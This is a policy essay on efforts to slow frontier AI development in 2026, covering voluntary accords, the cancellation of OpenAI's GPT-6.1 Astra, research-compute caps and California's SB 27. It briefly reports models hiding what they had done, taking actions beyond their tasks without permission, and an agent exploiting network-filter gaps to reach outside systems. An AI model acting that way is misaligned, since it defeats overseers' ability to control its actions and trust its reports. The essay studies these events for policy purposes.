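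The companies could also benefit from replacing regulation with promises. Basu writes that the White House accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to that summer's safety failures. OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent on the day it signed the accord. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

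A coordinated slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei argues that it would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That gives his rivals a reason to join, but it also gives customers and smaller competitors a reason to be wary. He acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour.

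None of this shows that the warnings are insincere. A chief executive can fear a technology and still profit from saying so, and employees who own shares in a developer could lose money if it slowed down. Better evidence of sincerity comes from what companies give up when they could have carried on.

### What developers did after September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions closely enough, hid what it had or had not done, and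 took actions beyond its task without asking permission.

The decision was probably expensive, since OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. No law is known to have forced the company to cancel the model. The EU's Code, which OpenAI has signed, may have contributed, because it commits the company to releasing only models whose risks the company considers acceptable. The White House accord was signed a day after the decision, so it could explain the decision only if OpenAI was already preparing to sign.

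Epoch AI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the cancelled model, the delay was less than seven weeks.

OpenAI had also paused training for a second time. On September 20, an agent assigned to look up information exploited a gap in its test environment's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. On September 25, the company announced that it had paused training, testing and tool use for its latest models, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). It abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment. ChatGPT continued as normal. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause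 to agents that had probed government websites.

OpenAI's decision to stop training in September is better evidence of a change at the company than its August pause. After the outage in early July, it had let its tests resume, but in September it stopped training over an incident it considered less serious than the earlier ones. The attack on Hugging Face and the attention it brought are the most likely reasons for the change.

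北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the setup of some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. These were responses to its own break-ins. Anthropic also postponed its next frontier training run to January. Amodei did not tie that delay to any incident, and it fits his essay better than the other measures do.

Most of the accord's signers nevertheless kept competing. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon in October, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-November. Six weeks after signing, Musk predicted that xAI's Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK.

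### What the capability trend can show so far

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 20, 2026) gives little sign of a slowdown. METR estimates that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks, mostly in software.

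This does not prove that the promises failed, because METR published its estimate only 52 days after the companies signed the accord, about half the doubling time. The trend is also based on many earlier models, and developers may have trained even the newest ones partly before September. The estimate might have been almost the same even if every company had stopped training on the day of the signing.

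The trend does show why a company might hesitate to slow down alone. At the rate METR estimates, a rival that kept going during a two-month delay would lengthen its models' time horizon by nearly half.

Outsiders would take even longer to notice a slowdown inside the companies, because they mostly measure released models. Anthropic's postponed training run is easier to check than a general promise, because the company named the month training would start. METR's staff at Anthropic could confirm the date. Even if training starts in January as planned, the public may not have access to the model for months, and a late release could have other causes.

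## Caps on research compute and California's SB 27

Developers that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, but a government can set one limit for all of them. In late 2026, two forecasters and then a California senator proposed capping the share of its computing power that a developer may use to make its models more capable. No government has imposed such a cap and no developer is known to have adopted one, though Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift computing power from research to serving users. All estimates of a cap's effects therefore come from calculations or forecasting models.

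### How a verified cap would work

Larsen and Dean, who work at the group behind Plan A, would first have a company log every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, on which kind of chip and for how long. For research jobs, the company would also record the code, the data, and any AI agent that started the job. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and use AI tools and human reviewers to classify the jobs. Capabilities research would include training more capable models, testing new algorithms, producing training data, and work that improves both safety and capabilities.

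The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate. It would also describe about 30 randomly selected projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be selected. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Larsen and Dean suggest putting these figures in the company's SB 53 framework at first, and later in its financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards order their own checks.

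In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the invented company from their example disclosure shifts computing power away from capabilities research once outsiders can trust the figures.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
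| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1 or 2% serves customers whose exchanges the company later trains on, so this share counts towards capabilities. Under a cap, the company would keep all its chips and could earn money from most of those it moved out of research, if enough customers wanted the extra service. A cap would therefore cost the company less than switching those chips off.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Forecasters in their group expect AI to be able to fully automate AI research sometime in 2027, so the delay would move that into 2028. The estimate can hold only if the cap covers every company near the frontier, because an exempt rival could reach full automation on the original schedule. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year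 would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple example, which is not the model behind Larsen and Dean's estimate, helps explain why a cap gains a limited amount of time. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in January 2027, uses 64% of it for capabilities research, and triples its total every year. A 15% cap cuts its research computing from 64 units to 15, a factor of about 4.3.

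| Date | Total computing power | Research without a cap | Research with a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 100 | 64 | 15 |
| January 2028 | 300 | 192 | 45 |
| Late April 2028 | 427 | 273 | 64 |
| January 2029 | 900 | 576 | 135 |

After about 1.3 years, the company has as much research computing as it had before the cap. From then on it has more, though always 4.3 times less than it would have had without the cap. The company therefore stays 1.3 years behind its original path. To hold research computing at 15 units, a regulator would have to lower the cap to 5% after one year and to less than 2% after two.

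Tripling is a reasonable assumption. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Compute Is Doubling Every 7 Months* reports a June 2026 Epoch AI estimate of slightly faster growth, which would shorten the 1.3 years to 1.2. But Epoch AI's data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and a single company may grow at a different rate.

A company under a cap would presumably drop its least promising experiments first, so its progress would slow by less than a factor of 4.3. But discoveries build on each other, and a company that regained its old level of research computing in 2028 would have missed more than a year of them. The result is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of one year, but the similarity is not evidence that either is right.

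### What SB 27 would require

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026, the same day as AB 1 and with the same sponsors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis so far in *Analyzing SB 27*. They have advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and support the bill, but they also list many faults in it.

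The strictest rules would apply to a "very large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting computing power and staff pay. Becker said the bill would cover the five companies moving fastest but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

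From April 1, 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power these companies could spend on frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. They would also have to wait a set period after last changing a model's weights before using it to automate frontier research. During that period they could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the waiting period, so nobody can say how much it would slow these companies down.

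The April date is ambitious because California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house agrees that the matter is urgent.

From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could require that a minimum share of computing power go to safety, or limit the pace of progress in other ways. Mowshowitz thinks this could include speed limits and even absolute limits on capability. The office would review the research cap and the waiting period every quarter. Before acting, it would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

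The companies would also publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on how they divide their computing power, what their models can do, and how much AI speeds up their employees' work. The speedup estimates would come from staff surveys. METR found serious problems with a similar survey at Anthropic, so the state would need to look closely at the questions.

Independent verification of the reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit companies before then. Larsen and Dean propose the opposite order. In the illustrative calculation, a company that came under a 15% cap in April 2027 would return to its old level of research by the end of July 2028, before the law required an independent check of its figures. Verification should start with or before the cap, even if the first audits are crude.

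A court could order a company to comply and fine it for each day of each violation. The maximum daily fine would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too. If legislators chose 1%, a company with revenue of $50 billion would face up to $500 million a day for a single violation. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Lifland and colleagues worry that the penalties might be too weak because they include no criminal charges, but their strength depends largely on the missing percentage.

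Only the attorney general could enforce the law. The current one, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, as Focal News reports.

### Other ways to control the pace

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three types of rule. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development. Safety gates let a company continue only after it meets a safety standard. Speed limits restrict how much progress a company may make in a given time. Leicht thinks a lasting policy would combine all three in sequence. SB 27's research cap is an input limit, and the bill would let the state add speed limits later. The EU's Code of Practice contains something like a safety gate, except that each company judges for itself whether it has passed.

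In August, Lifland and colleagues listed four options for the United States. They differ greatly in what someone would have to check.

| Option | Example | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | That no training or research continues |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | How companies divide their computing power |
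| Older models only | AI research uses only models that finished training at least 9 months earlier | Which models do research inside the company |
| Limit on risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | How dangerous the company's work is |

The minimum shares would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, far less than the 15% cap. In the illustrative calculation, a company would need about 2.3 years to regain its old level.

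Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on risk the best option in principle. Such a limit would let a company move quickly when it had good evidence that its work was safe, and would give it a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. But someone has to estimate the risk, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase. A cap on research compute doesn't require that estimate, but it also delays progress that would have been harmless.

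The forecasters and Dario Amodei disagree partly over this. On November 30, Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving governments that power but thinks caps on research compute are more promising. Lifland has the better argument, at least until risk assessments improve, because governments that rely on unreliable tests could fail to block the most dangerous models.

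IFP, a think tank that wants faster scientific and technological progress, proposes acting only if automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then get incentives to move resources elsewhere, for example into helping people use existing AI. IFP points out that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. Waiting for a threshold avoids those delays while the danger is low, but someone has to notice in time that a company has crossed it.

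Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to trying one of 14 days. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept it up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a similar estimate for superintelligence. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they do not independently confirm each other.

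Anthropic's experiment is the closest thing to a trial of any part of SB 27. It could show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research without much disruption, but it will reveal little about the effects of a much longer wait or about whether a company less interested in the idea would comply.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) expect a cap on research compute to slow research immediately and a waiting period to have more lasting benefits. They would combine the two, as SB 27 does.

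### Research under another name

Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game. A company could describe capabilities research as safety research, or disguise its own experiments as work for customers. Those experiments might be hard to detect because some customers do not let the company keep their conversations, so an auditor could not read them.

Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If this means six percentage points of total computing power, a company under a 15% cap could secretly spend 21% on capabilities research. Cheating on that scale would shorten the delay in the illustrative calculation from 1.3 years to about one year.

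The random sample of 30 projects would catch large-scale relabelling fairly reliably. If a company had mislabelled 10% of the computing power it did not count as capabilities research, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 2%, the chance would be about 45%, though each new report would bring a new sample. The auditor would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research, and a short description by the company might not be enough for that, whereas the rechecks in Gujarat worked because engineers took their own readings.

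The August proposal avoids part of this problem. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from the compute they counted as safety research. An auditor would not have to decide whether a project was about safety, because a company that used the allowance for capabilities research would be giving the results to its competitors. This seems more reliable than a definition of safety research, at least for research that is safe to publish.

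SB 27 counts operations but lets each company choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues warn that a company could choose the method, and assign its chips to tasks, in whatever way makes its research share look smallest. Companies with many kinds of chips could do this most easily. The state could largely prevent it by setting one conversion table for all companies.

Another weakness of capping research's share of computing power is that a company can raise its research allowance by increasing its total. Under a 15% cap, every 85 units it adds for customers would allow it another 15 for research, and it could add customer use by offering free access. Companies with the most chips would also keep the largest research programmes. According to Mowshowitz, the commentator Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about caps on a fraction of computing power. An absolute limit on research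 computing would not rise with a company's total, but it would be harder to set fairly for companies of different sizes.

### Smaller models and better algorithms

Lifland and colleagues are most concerned that SB 27's research cap and waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model just below this threshold can probably beat the older, larger models that a company could still use during a wait of several months. A company could therefore avoid the waiting period, and perhaps the cap, by using smaller models for its research. The $1 billion test has the same gap because it counts only research spending on models above the threshold. Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or revise the exemption for smaller models, and without that change the bill might accomplish very little.

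Even without the exemption, better algorithms would weaken the cap over time, just as they would weaken MIRI's limit on training runs. But developers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a research cap would slow these improvements too, while a limit on only large training runs would not. Lifland argues that such a limit would create a "software overhang", in which improvements accumulate unused and then cause a sudden jump when training resumes. The unused improvements could also be stolen in the meantime.

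Anthropic's postponed training run is an example of a delay that does not affect research. In Lifland's model, a six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A cap that stayed at one number for years would gradually stop working, so a regulator would have to measure how capable models were becoming and tighten the cap if progress remained too fast. In their August list, Lifland and colleagues recommend combining many tests into a single index and keeping some private, so that companies cannot train their models to pass them.

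### Moving the research elsewhere

A company might comply with the cap by paying someone else to do the research. Under SB 27, start-ups could use the big developers' newest models for AI research without any wait, and their work would not count towards the developers' caps. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the developers. Larsen and Dean also regard outside computing power as one of the most worrying loopholes, because a company could exploit it without lying outright. They want companies to state explicitly in each disclosure that they are not doing this. Legislators could go further and count any research that a developer commissions or buys towards its cap.

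Relocation to another state is harder to prevent. Frontier developers already use data centres outside California, so an effective cap would have to include those. A company could then argue in court that California was regulating research in Texas. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raised nearly all of those pigs in other states. But that law concerned sales in California, and a rule about research that a company never sells there would probably be harder to defend.

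A federal cap would remove any reason for developers to move to another state. At present, Congress is more likely to preempt California's rules than to copy them.

### Competition from China

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. If those models and algorithms were less advanced, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

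This is only a partial answer, because it would not slow the research that Chinese companies do themselves. The more their progress comes from that research, the faster they would close the gap. Lifland accepts that a domestic slowdown has limits. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. In his view, slowing down first would gain time and show China that the United States was serious.

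Leicht doubts that competition with China will stop American politicians from acting, because the American lead is large enough and AI is alarming enough. He may be right about the politics, but even a large lead can run out. A cap that sets developers back about a year is easier to justify if the government uses that year to negotiate and can loosen the cap if the talks fail.

An international cap would also need stronger verification. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a non-expert who used AI heavily, reports that the technical tools for checking what another country's data centres are doing are not ready to deploy. An American auditor could read a company's internal logs and interview its staff. China and the United States would be much less willing to give each other that access.

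### Whether officials could set the limit

SB 27 would give an emergency services office broad discretion. Every quarter, its officials would decide how much research five companies could do, using reports that nobody independent had to verify for the first 18 months. A cap set too high would change nothing, while one set too low could hold back useful products and medical research for little gain in safety. Officials would also face intense lobbying, since a few percentage points in the cap could be worth billions of dollars to a company.

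Even a quarterly review might be too slow, because at the rate METR estimates, the length of tasks models can complete grows by almost 80% in three months.

Lifland and colleagues would start with simple rules, partly because governments can be incompetent or malicious. Officials can check a share of computing power more easily than a claim that a model is safe, and a company can challenge a published number in court more easily than a vague judgement. SB 27's requirement to consider less burdensome options gives companies some further protection but could slow the office down in an emergency.

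Mowshowitz writes that a year ago he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, because he would have worried too much that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks AI could begin to improve itself within a year. People who doubt that forecast have much less reason to accept the risk of bad implementation. According to a more cautious assessment in Noahpinion, for example, there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but it is unclear how much this would speed up AI or endanger anyone.

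The same assessment still favours some preparation, partly because a political backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Leicht similarly expects that frightened politicians with no workable way to slow AI down would do something blunt, such as closing a laboratory or two. SB 11, another bill introduced in California on December 7, would already impose an outright moratorium. Both arguments support building the disclosure and audit system now, even for people who are unsure whether the government should ever use it to enforce a cap.
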